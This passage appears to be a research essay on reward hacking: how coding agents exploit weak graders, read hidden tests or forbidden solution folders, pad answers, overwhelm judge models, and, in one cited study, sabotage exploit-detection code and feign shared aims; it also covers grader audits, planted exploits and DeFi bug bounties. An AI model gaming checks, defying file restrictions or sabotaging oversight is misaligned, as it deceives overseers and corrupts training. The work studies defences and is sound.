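Real agents think about their graders. *The Verification Horizon* records coding agents that considered hidden tests and the grader's likely behavior when choosing their final patch. In training experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like text in its answers, which overwhelmed the grader's judging model. The developers stopped this by adding a style check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reasoning about reward became more common during training.

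Hidden tests and protected files also leak. According to the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), the AI company Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.2 learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. *CoHARL* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes changes to the software around an agent. In one search, all six proposals were attempts to restore access to hidden tests, and an automatic check rejected them. Since many coding tasks come from public projects, a model may also have seen the "hidden" tests before it starts training on the task.

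In cryptography, designers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key, which the designers can easily replace. Test inputs can play a similar role if the grader generates new ones at random after the agent submits its work, because the agent can't predict them even if it has read the grader. In *Multi-step SWE*, one submission stored its answers to repeated inputs and appeared to speed up a calculation by a factor of 194, compared with 38 for the reference solution. The developers then changed the inputs on every timed run.

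This works for programs that the grader can run on many inputs. It is harder to apply to a task such as configuring a particular server. For a few tasks, no grader in the usual setup can work. Zhong and colleagues give the example of securely erasing a file, which leaves the same visible result as deleting it normally. Developers should give such a task a different setup or drop it.

A developer can hide the grader's code from the agent in training and still show it to the attacker in an audit. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from their attacker, the loop found fewer flaws, and Opus 5 later beat the repaired graders without hints in 25.8% of attempts, compared with 12.1% when the attacker had seen the code. DeFi protocols face attackers who can read their code because it is public, and developers of private graders would do well to adopt the same test voluntarily. An audit should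 report attack success rates with the code hidden and with it visible, but judge the grader's soundness mainly by the second, because the code may not stay secret through a long training run.

### What repair costs

Running the loop on 105 Terminal-Bench tasks cost Zeng and colleagues $152.59 in model fees, or $1.45 a task. The average per task was $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. These figures leave out the cost of preparation and of some calls to the judging and reviewing models. But even at ten times $1.45, repairing a Terminal-Bench task would cost far less than the $480 that Mechanize projects for one group of 64 training attempts.

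Human repair costs more. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro, where Dan and colleagues repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks. According to the paper's detailed account, the engineers spent those hours judging problems that automated audits had flagged in 200 tasks, or about two hours a task. Many of the other repairs changed only the grading files, for example to stop a grader from running irrelevant tests. Dividing the hours by 480 tasks gives about 50 minutes each, which is probably too low.

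In their two hours, the engineers did different work from what the loop did for $1.45. They decided whether the instruction asked for what the tests checked, and they could rewrite it if it did not. The loop uses the instruction without questioning or changing it, so a developer may need both the loop and human review.

A task often needs several repairs. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark that AI models audited and repaired, 237 tasks went through an average of 4.22 accepted rounds of repair. Some developers drop faulty tasks instead. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of training methods for coding agents, excluded 113 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

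Repairs also make earlier scores out of date. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faulty instructions and graders. After the fixes, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, although the ranking hardly changed. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires users to run the agents again. They have to if the agent's workspace has changed, but can regrade saved attempts if only the grader has.

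Repairs need to continue after the first round. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behavior.

### Planting exploits to measure detection

Even a repaired grader will miss some exploits, and a developer can't count them from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why with two hypothetical training runs that have the same prompts, answers and scores. Every rewarded answer is right in one run, but some are wrong in the other. If the grader is the only source of information about correctness, the two records are identical, so a monitor that reads only the record can't tell them apart.

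One way around this is to plant exploits the developer already knows how to detect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using text games such as Wordle. They hid the solution in a file or put a bug in the game's code, and their software recorded every time a model used one, so nobody had to judge afterward whether the model had cheated. On average, 12 models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of trials, and in separate experiments most models did so more often as the games got harder.

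*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, placing the reference solution and the tests in a monitored folder the agent could reach. With no warning, GPT-5.6-Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning and 59.8% with the general one. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when told not to read that specific folder.

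The rates without a warning are hard to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were but did not forbid reading them, so some agents may have opened them while exploring the workspace. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. Opening a file after an explicit warning not to is much clearer evidence of a problem. The study also counts only exploits that the researchers planted, so its figures can't be used as a total rate of cheating.

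Planted exploits could also test a monitor. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the benchmark's team plans to have a judging model examine every passing attempt that developers submit. Suppose agents use planted exploits in 40 attempts and the judge flags 30, or 75%. If it also correctly flags 60 attempts that use natural exploits, the best estimate of the total number of such attempts is 60 / 0.75 = 80. This assumes that planted exploits are as hard to detect as natural ones. A planted exploit that involves copying from a conspicuous folder is probably easier to detect, in which case the true number would be higher than 80.

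A planted exploit that earns reward during training would teach the model to cheat. The developer can give a score of zero to attempts that use the exploit, but the model may then learn to avoid only planted exploits. It is safer to plant exploits in separate test runs that do not update the model.

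## What proofs and exact checks can show about a grader

Planted exploits let a developer estimate what a monitor misses. A mathematical proof can cover every input, not only the ones somebody tried, but it establishes only the property someone has written down.

A developer who relies on a grader needs its code to implement its specification, the specification to capture the task, and the agent to be unable to tamper with the grader or the data it reads. A proof can settle whether the code implements the specification. It can also rule out tampering, but only by routes included in its model of the system. It can rule out some errors in the specification, but it can't show that the specification captures the task, because the task exists only as somebody's intention.

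### A grader for sorting

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the specification requires the output to be in order. In Python, the grader might be

```python
def grade(x, y):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(y, y[1:]))
```

where x is the input and y is the agent's output. The code compares each number in y with the next one. A verification tool could prove that it returns true exactly when y is in order, for lists of any length. Yet the grader accepts an empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2], because an empty list has no neighboring numbers in the wrong order. It also accepts [7]. Certora's proofs about Balancer had the same weakness.

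The missing property is that y must contain the same numbers as x, each the same number of times:

```python
from collections import Counter

def grade(x, y):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(y, y[1:]))
    return in_order and Counter(x) == Counter(y)
```

The number 3 appears once in [3, 1, 2] and not at all in the empty list, so the grader now rejects the empty list. A repair that compared only lengths would have accepted [0, 0, 0].

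A proof can now show that exactly one output satisfies the specification for each input, so no wrong list can pass. The smallest number has to come first, and the same argument applies to the rest of the list. The proof still can't show that the user wanted ascending order, or that a very slow program would be acceptable.

Tampering is a separate problem. If the grader calls the agent's function on x and then runs `grade(x, y)`, this submission passes:

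```python
def submission(x):
    x.clear()
    return x
```

Python passes the function the original list, not a copy, so the submission can empty it. The grader then compares two empty lists and correctly finds that they match. Everything proved about `grade` still holds, but `x` is no longer the list the task asked the agent to sort. Passing a copy fixes this case, and running the submission in a separate process blocks many others. A proof could cover the tampering only if it also modeled the code that calls `grade` and the memory the agent can change.

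### When models exploit a weak specification

The sorting grader checks one output at a time, so a lookup table would still pass if the agent knew the test inputs. Some training environments avoid this by requiring a proof about the submitted program. In Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, the specification is part of the program, and a built-in checker tries to prove that the code meets it for every input. As *Re:Form* (2025) puts it, a successful proof confirms that the code is correct "according to its specifications". If the specification requires only that the output be in order, this program earns full reward:

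```
method Sort(x: seq<int>) returns (y: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |y| ==> y[i] <= y[j]
{
  y := [];
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the specification. Adding `ensures multiset(y) == multiset(x)`, which requires the same numbers, makes the proof fail.

Models learn to do this in training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model writing Dafny returned constants or did nothing when that satisfied a weak specification. Some tasks included helper functions that already computed the answer, and the model called them. It also drifted toward standard templates that compiled but proved nothing, because the reward gave partial credit for code that compiled. The proof checker made no mistake in these cases. The proposed remedy is to filter out tasks whose specifications are trivial, leak the answer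 or misstate the task.

The opposite problem arises when the model has to write the specification for existing code. It can write `ensures true`, which holds for any output, or `requires false`, which no input can satisfy. Both are easy to prove. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that such an empty specification can score higher than a serious attempt whose proof fails, so training may push the model toward writing empty ones. *SpecRL* gives zero reward to these specifications and to any answer that changes the code or adds an `assume` statement, which makes the checker accept a claim without proof. These rules catch the obvious cases, but they would miss a specification that is incomplete but not empty, such as "the output is in order".

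Sometimes the specifications in a dataset are already faulty. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a set for Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, had conditions that were always true, so any program was trivial to verify. To filter the set, *ExVerus* used a language model to judge five times whether each task's specification was trivial, took a majority vote and kept 67 tasks. The choice of what to prove formally therefore depended on a model's informal judgment. A first step that needs less computation is to test each specification on outputs known to be wrong. For sorting, the empty list, [7] and [0, 0, 0] would expose the weak specifications above.

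### Fuzzing a grader

Most graders have no formal specification, but a developer can still generate wrong answers and see which ones pass. Ray tested three kinds of deliberately faulty graders this way. They accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool requests (structured messages that tell another program what to do) and 56% of wrong programs.

Ray then added checks one at a time to see which mattered. For the tool requests, a check on the tool's name cut false acceptance only from 87% to 75%. Adding a check on the values in the request, such as a date or a recipient, cut it to 37%, and three checks on the format removed the rest. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer accounted for most of the reduction in false acceptance, and a check for contradictory answers did not reduce it further.

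The final rate of zero is less impressive than it looks, because Ray designed both the wrong answers and the strict graders. As Ray notes, a rate of zero on the generated cases does not mean a rate of zero on all possible answers.

The tests on existing open-source software are more informative. The tool `math-verify` accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All 10 contained the right value, but not as a marked final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the instruction required, so fuzzing raised a question about the specification. Another tool, `jsonschema`, rejected all 80 wrong tool requests, but it could not parse any of them, so this result doesn't show that it can detect wrong requests. A fuzzing report should therefore state how many cases the grader could read, and include correct answers to show that it doesn't reject everything.

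*Gaia2* describes fuzzing a more complicated grader. The agent works with simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar, and the grader compares every action that changes something with a reference list. It requires an exact match for items such as an email's ID and uses a language model to compare free text. The tests altered correct sequences of actions, with some changes that should affect the verdict and others that should not. *Gaia2* reports that these tests were quick and useful, but warns that they "only catch anticipated behaviors".

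Unanticipated code-like answers confused the judging model during training. In one case, the task asked which contact shared the most events with the user. The agent replied that it could now count the events, then wrote a long series of nested conditional statements and never gave a name. This happened on search tasks, where a single message to the user was the only action graded, so the agent had to deceive the judge only once. A fuzzer could have found this exploit only if someone had thought to generate meaningless code as an answer.

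The developers also compared the grader with human labels on 450 attempts. Of the attempts the grader accepted, 99% were real successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged everything by itself. This strongly supports using exact checks wherever possible. But the 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, not from a model trained against this grader, so the 99% may not hold under training.

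### An experiment where the right score is known

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a computer can work out the true score of every attempt. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the user has logged in. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out the decision for each one. A model receives the rules and a decision, and has to explain in two to four sentences which features caused the decision.

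A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever the others are. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

Explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision lose points. In one case from training, the model cited eight features, but only three mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, for a score of 0.55. A grader that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave the same explanation 1.00, because adding irrelevant features never makes a set insufficient.

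That was one of seven faulty graders. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each, and recorded the true score without using it in training. They also audited the graders on prepared explanations of known quality, including incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. The selection error is the chance that a grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. A positive bias means the grader scores too high on average. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two training runs.

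| What the grader checked | Selection error | Bias | True score after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact score, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Stated decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Exact score, misreading 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score, with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
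| Exact score, merging similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Exact score, with a language model finding the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall graders by padding its explanations with extra features. In one run against the sufficiency grader, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, while under the exact score it fell. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding. The grader that checked only the stated decision failed because it gave nearly every attempt full marks, so in 137 of 150 training steps the model had no difference in scores to learn from.

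The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size. Graders with low selection error did little or no harm, and the padded explanations had already exposed the weakness that training went on to exploit. In the original runs, the loss from an optimistic grader was roughly 1.81 times its selection error times the share of training steps that taught the model anything. However, the researchers computed the audit figures in the table after those runs had finished, so the formula describes the results and did not forecast them. (An earlier audit, on one set of rules, ranked the graders similarly but left out the language model.)

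Later runs with different software and a second model were a fairer test. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of weights trained, but none accounted for it. A developer can use such an audit to decide which grader to repair, but not to conclude that the expected damage is small enough to accept.

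Even when a computer calculates a score exactly, someone has to choose the formula. On real access rules it had not seen, the model trained to pad its explanations got the highest average true score, 0.779, against about 0.74 for the models trained on the exact score. The differences were within the margin of error, but the model was clearly padding, since it cited nearly every feature. The formula did not penalize padding enough on those rules.

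### Where no exact specification exists

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can fail. The judging model may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important.

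To measure how often the judge misapplied criteria, they trained models on medical and science questions and had a panel of three leading models recheck its decisions. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. At the first medical checkpoint, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors, a criterion asked for two things and the judge marked it as met when the answer satisfied only one, which suggests splitting such criteria before training.

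The rubric remained flawed even when a stronger judge applied it. The panel compared answers to medical questions from before and after training with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

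The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. The model learned to include more, much as the models in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment learned to cite more. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether reweighting the rubrics would help, and their final comparison used model judges, which may share blind spots. Still, developers can inexpensively check any rubric by comparing answers with and without it.

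### What training does with a flaw

Two experiments with small models give very different answers about how much a faulty grader matters.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* trained a model with half a billion parameters to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer by replacing each digit with two digits from a table. The grader checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt contained a "hint" with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

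Correct answers earned as much as copied ones, so it may seem odd that they nearly disappeared. If p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

correct answers = p × (1 − q)

Training rewards a higher p and is indifferent to q, which rose from 56% to 98%. Under idealized training, the paper shows that the logarithm of the ratio of wrong accepted answers to correct ones changes at the rate

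p(1 − p) × (L + q × d²)

Here d² measures how differently the model's weights respond when it produces the two kinds of answer. The term q × d² is never negative, and it grows as wrong answers become more common, so exploits can grow faster as they spread. L is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor wrong accepted answers even more. L can also be negative and reverse the growth.

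The other experiment used a grader that people train models on. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One copy was graded with the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other with an extended set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang used five random seeds and had registered the main comparison in advance. On new exercises, the model trained with the extended tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the true difference was very probably below 0.75 points.

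The original tests rewarded some wrong code. On the exercises that an audit had flagged as weak, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the additional tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these attempts and found that about half were wrong, while the rest mostly reflected faults in the additional tests or time limits. But the share of rewarded attempts that were wrong did not grow during training, or in runs twice as long with two other models. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes.

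The contrast could be explained by how widely each exploit worked. Copying the hint worked on every question, including the ones used for the final test, whereas a wrong MBPP program usually works only on its own exercise. It could also matter that most of the MBPP tests rewarded the right skill, while the digit grader gave the model no incentive to get the first ten digits right. Model size and length of training probably don't explain the contrast, since both models were small and the one that collapsed had made only 320 attempts, far fewer than Zhang's.

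The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start of training also matters. More than half of the accepted digit answers were wrong before reinforcement learning began, because the researchers had taught the model to copy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* varied this share in a simpler simulation. When it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising. Roughly 15% of Zhang's rewarded attempts were wrong, which is closer to the 10% case. No experiment has varied all these factors together, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

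An auditor's first priority is to repair flaws that a single trick can exploit across many tasks. The number of flawed tasks matters less. Zhang's results don't show that weak tests are safe for larger models, which can find general tricks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never tries.

Both papers also offer safeguards that take little work. Zhang's audit takes 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and measures how many of those that pass the original tests fail the additional ones. Its ranking of the exercises closely matched where training later rewarded wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* checked a random quarter of accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. Correctness then rose to 95.2% instead of collapsing, with an average of 72 checks per run. Those checks were always right, whereas human reviewers would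 make some mistakes.

### From reward exploits to wider misbehavior

Task scores can miss another kind of damage, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, when asked to work on code for detecting reward exploits, tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

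Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies were effective: preventing the exploits, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. With the last remedy, which the researchers call "inoculation prompting", the model still cheated on the tasks, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehavior. This is probably because the model no longer learns to think of itself as something that breaks rules.

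The experiment does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits and chose vulnerable environments. Zhang points out that the wrong MBPP programs looked like honest attempts and that the MBPP experiment did not test for wider misbehavior. An exploit that the model recognizes as cheating may therefore be worse than an honest error that earns the same undeserved reward, and an audit should record which it has found. Inoculation prompting helps against exploits that the audit misses, but it does not fix the grader, and a model that earns its reward by cheating still hasn't learned the task.

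## Bug bounties, for people and for the models being trained

Any audit will miss some flaws, and whoever finds them later needs a reason to report them. DeFi protocols offer bug bounties to give those people a paid alternative to theft. A model in training earns reward, rather than money, by exploiting a flaw in its grader. A developer could therefore try to give the model more reward for reporting a flaw than for exploiting it.

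### How a DeFi bounty sets its price

Hydration is a lending and exchange protocol with its own blockchain. Its bounty covers only code running on the live blockchain, according to terms that Immunefi's *Hydration* (2023) lists as last updated in July 2026. A researcher who reports a serious flaw must supply working attack code, tested on a private copy of the blockchain. A simulated attack must pay all the usual fees, allow for other traders correcting prices at least once every five blocks, and finish within two hours.

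For flaws in the blockchain code, Hydration pays $1,000 at the lowest severity, $2,500 for medium and $5,000 to $10,000 for high. A critical flaw earns 10% of the funds directly affected, with a minimum of $15,000 and a maximum of $222,222. One that endangers $1 million therefore pays $100,000. One that endangers $20 million pays $222,222, or 1.1%. The maximum keeps the bounty affordable, but it also means that honesty competes worst with theft when the most money is at stake. (Another passage in the same terms gives the maximum as $500,000, which invites a dispute.)

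The program has worked at least once. In June 2025 a researcher reported a flaw that could have let some depositors create more pool shares than they were entitled to. Hydration assessed the report and stopped new deposits to the affected pool within two hours, then proposed an emergency upgrade.

### Wormhole's $10 million payment

Wormhole connects blockchains so that users can move assets between them. Thieves stole about $325 million from it in early 2022. Its bug bounty opened on Immunefi on February 11 of that year. Wormhole offered up to $10 million for a critical flaw and $100,000 for the next level down, so its classification of a report could change the payment by as much as $9.9 million.

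On February 24, a researcher using the name satya0x reported a critical flaw, which Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* explains in detail. Wormhole's contract on Ethereum had two parts. A proxy held the assets and forwarded every call to an implementation, which held the code. A group of signers called Guardians could approve a new implementation. The implementation also had its own list of Guardians, and an earlier bug fix had accidentally undone the setup of that list. An attacker could have

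1. called the setup function on the implementation and named themselves as its Guardian;
2. published a contract containing an instruction to self-destruct;
3. approved an "upgrade" to that contract, which would have made the implementation run the instruction and delete itself.

The proxy would then have forwarded every call to an empty address. Nobody could have repaired it, because the upgrade code was in the deleted part. The attacker could not have withdrawn the money but could have threatened to lock it up forever unless Wormhole paid a ransom. According to PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted*, the contract held $736 million at the time.

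Wormhole confirmed the flaw and fixed it the same day by calling the setup function and naming the real Guardians. It paid satya0x the full $10 million, about 1.4% of the money at risk and five times the previous record.

A researcher would earn much less for the same flaw today. Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022), updated in November 2026, lists a maximum of $1 million for critical flaws and $250,000 for those that lock up funds permanently. Wormhole normally pays these rewards in its own token, whose price could fall before the researcher is allowed to sell.

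### Rewards for thieves

In December 2026 an attacker forged a price update that made Hydration value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, then borrowed against it. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* reports that Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker 10% to return the money. That is about $223,000, almost exactly the maximum Hydration's bug bounty pays for an honest report. It is unclear whether a report of this flaw would have qualified, since the bounty covers only Hydration's own code and forbids testing with price oracles.

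Once the money is gone, such an offer makes sense, because users would rather recover 90% than nothing. But anyone who expects the offer has less reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. A thief can collect the same sum as an honest researcher without arguing about severity, and can still decide to keep everything. The main deterrent is legal risk, since prosecutors can still bring charges even if the protocol promises not to pursue the thief.

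The thief may also negotiate a much larger share. *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how self-described white hats (well-intentioned hackers) took $320 million from the Liquid Network in September. They told its operator to fix the bug, returned most of the money and kept $47 million, or about 15%. That was nearly five times what Wormhole had paid for a report that put nobody's money in danger.

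### What bounties and contests pay

The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026) reports that researchers earned $2.32 million through Immunefi that month, bringing the total to $143.1 million. Immunefi counted 374 threats prevented, an average of about $6,200 each. For critical flaws, Immunefi gives a median payment of $20,000 and a mean of $114,355 between January 2021 and February 2026. The Wormhole payment makes up about 9% of the money paid for critical flaws.

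Immunefi compares the median payment of $20,000 with a loss of about $25 million from a typical theft, a ratio of 1,250. But the $25 million is a mean, and the mean payment is much higher than the median. Comparing means gives a ratio of about 214. The payments are then worthwhile if more than one critical report in 214 prevents an average theft. That seems likely, although this calculation leaves out the cost of reading incorrect reports.

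In an audit contest, many researchers examine the same code for a limited time, usually before launch, and share a prize according to what they find. Immunefi compared 58 of its contests with 1,178 private audits by leading firms. The Block reported that the contests found an average of 6.2 serious flaws and the audits found 1.5. It put the cost of finding a critical flaw at $6,548 in a contest and about $66,000 in an audit. Immunefi sells contests, and the contests and audits did not cover the same code. Larger or less mature projects may choose contests, which would raise the number of flaws that contests find.

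The cost per flaw also depends on how many flaws are left. Before Uniswap released its fourth version, 500 researchers took part in a $2.35 million contest and found no severe flaw, according to Fortune's *Uniswap offers biggest ever bug bounty* (2024). The code had also been through nine audits. Uniswap then offered up to $15.5 million for flaws, because it could not change the contracts after launch.

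### False reports and unpaid ones

AI has made plausible reports easy to write. In Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (2026), Barry Plunkett, co-CEO of the blockchain software developer Cosmos Labs, says submissions rose by 900%, to between 20 and 50 a day, with increases in both valid and invalid reports. Outside DeFi, the maintainer of the open-source program curl closed its bounty after estimating that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate of two to eight hours to review a report. At a 5% rate, that means 40 to 160 hours of work for every real flaw. Not every program receives so few useful reports. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions since 2017, or 19%.

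The platform Bugcrowd now suspends people for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row, according to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*. Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* proposes that researchers put down money with each report. The blockchain Injective already requires a $50 deposit, according to Cantina's *Injective* (2026), which lists 804 submissions since June.

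Suppose a researcher loses the $50 if the report is invalid and gets it back along with a reward R if it is valid. Sending the report pays if its chance of being valid is above

50 / (R + 50)

For a $1,000 reward, the threshold is 4.8%. For Injective's maximum of $500,000, it is 0.01%, so the deposit hardly discourages wild claims about critical flaws. The deposit may still deter someone who sends hundreds of reports without reading them.

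Researchers also have reason to distrust protocols. One reported a flaw that they said endangered $500 million, and accused Injective of fixing it, ignoring them for three months and then offering $50,000, a tenth of the maximum. Injective had not given its side when Protos published *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*. In its terms on Cantina, Injective now promises to acknowledge a critical report within 48 hours and sets deadlines for resolving it and paying the researcher. But only failures of the blockchain itself count as "critical". A flaw that exposes users' funds within one part of the system can count as "high", which pays at most $50,000.

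The cross-chain exchange THORChain closed its bug bounty, blaming AI-generated reports. In April 2026 the security startup V12 reported a critical flaw to it anyway and was not paid. In May an attacker took about $10.7 million. The Defiant's *V12 Says THORChain Silently Patched Its Critical Bug* notes that V12's description closely matches the flaw that outside investigators blamed for the theft, and that THORChain had written a fix but not yet installed it. THORChain denies any connection. V12 said it would publish attack code for other THORChain flaws, which could help thieves before users are safe.

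In both disputes, the researcher had to reveal the flaw before learning how much the bounty would be. A neutral platform and fixed deadlines help, but someone still has to decide how serious the flaw was.

### Could outsiders be paid to break graders?

As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory or benchmark appears to have a public bounty for reward exploits. Some companies pay people to build training environments with new tasks, but this gives nobody a reason to find flaws in existing tasks and can even discourage builders from looking hard for them.

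Giving researchers access would be the first obstacle, because labs pay several times more for exclusive environments and publishing them would let models memorize the tasks. A developer could instead run the environment on its own servers and give approved researchers the instruction, the workspace and a score. Researchers who cannot read the grader will find fewer flaws, so the developer could let some of them read it under a confidentiality agreement. A public benchmark could skip most of these precautions.

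Proof is easier than in DeFi in one respect, because the developer can run a submission in a clean copy of the environment and see whether it earns full reward. The researcher must also show that the submission does not satisfy the instruction, for example with a new test that meets the conditions Yao and colleagues set in *TestJack*. If the outcome depends on an ambiguous instruction, someone would still need to judge the case, and the developer should not be the only judge.

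No funds are at risk in a training environment, so the bounty could be a share of the cost of the training that a flaw would spoil. Mechanize projects a cost of $2,400 for training on one task five times. A 10% bounty would then pay $240 for a flaw in a single task and $240,000 for a trick that works on 1,000 tasks. This measure is crude, since a flaw rarely spoils every attempt, and the damage to the model's later behavior could matter far more than the computing time. But it gives researchers a reason to look for general tricks, which are the most urgent to repair.

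An exploit for a private grader has no obvious buyer, so a grader bounty, unlike a DeFi bounty, need only cover the researcher's time. The developer should first run its own automated attacks, which can cost under $2 a task, and exclude the flaws these find from the bounty to avoid paying outsiders to repeat the search. Wormhole likewise excludes flaws it already knows about. People who built an environment should be ineligible, because they could plant flaws and collect rewards for reporting them. Cantina's bounty terms for Injective, for example, bar contributors to the affected code.

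### Rewarding the model for a report

The model in training already sees every environment and makes thousands of attempts. A 2026 proposal would have the developer tell the model from the start to do the task and also look for flaws in the environment. The model would see its score after the attempt, and if the score looked too high for the work, it could withdraw its answer and write a bug report. An accepted report would earn more reward than the exploit, and a rejected one would bring a penalty. After accepting a report, the developer would repair the environment and return it to training.

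Suppose all 64 attempts at a task find the same exploit. In 60 of them the model submits the answer and earns 1, and in 4 it files a valid report and earns 2. The average reward is 1.0625. Training uses each attempt's reward minus this average as a multiplier, so it strengthens the reports (0.9375) and slightly weakens the exploits (−0.0625), even though the grader accepted them. But if no attempt contains a report, training has no reports to strengthen, even if the prompt says that reports earn more. The prompt therefore has to get the model to file a report at least occasionally.

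Dearnaley's *Reporting tasks as reward hackable* describes a similar scheme in which an accepted report earns about 110% of the reward for passing. As evidence, the model would submit two nearly identical answers that both look wrong, but only the one containing the exploit would pass. A panel of models would judge each report, and a person would confirm any the panel accepted. The developer would mix in environments believed to be secure to catch false reports. It would also add some with a known flaw and check whether the model exploited it, in order to catch missing reports.

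In another suggested check, the developer gives a weaker model the reported instructions and a random sample of tasks. If the model's reward rises sharply, and it agrees that the instructions describe an exploit, the report is valid. To test a repair, the developer repeats the experiment on the new version, where the instructions should no longer help.

A rise in a weaker model's reward would not be enough to confirm an exploit, because a good hint about solving the tasks honestly would also raise it. For a general exploit, the developer can use a task that has no honest solution, so that any reward must come from cheating. The check works less well for a flaw that is limited to a single task or that takes a strong model's skill to use. If the flaw gives access to a forbidden file or network, an ordinary program can confirm it without any model.

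### When false reports pay

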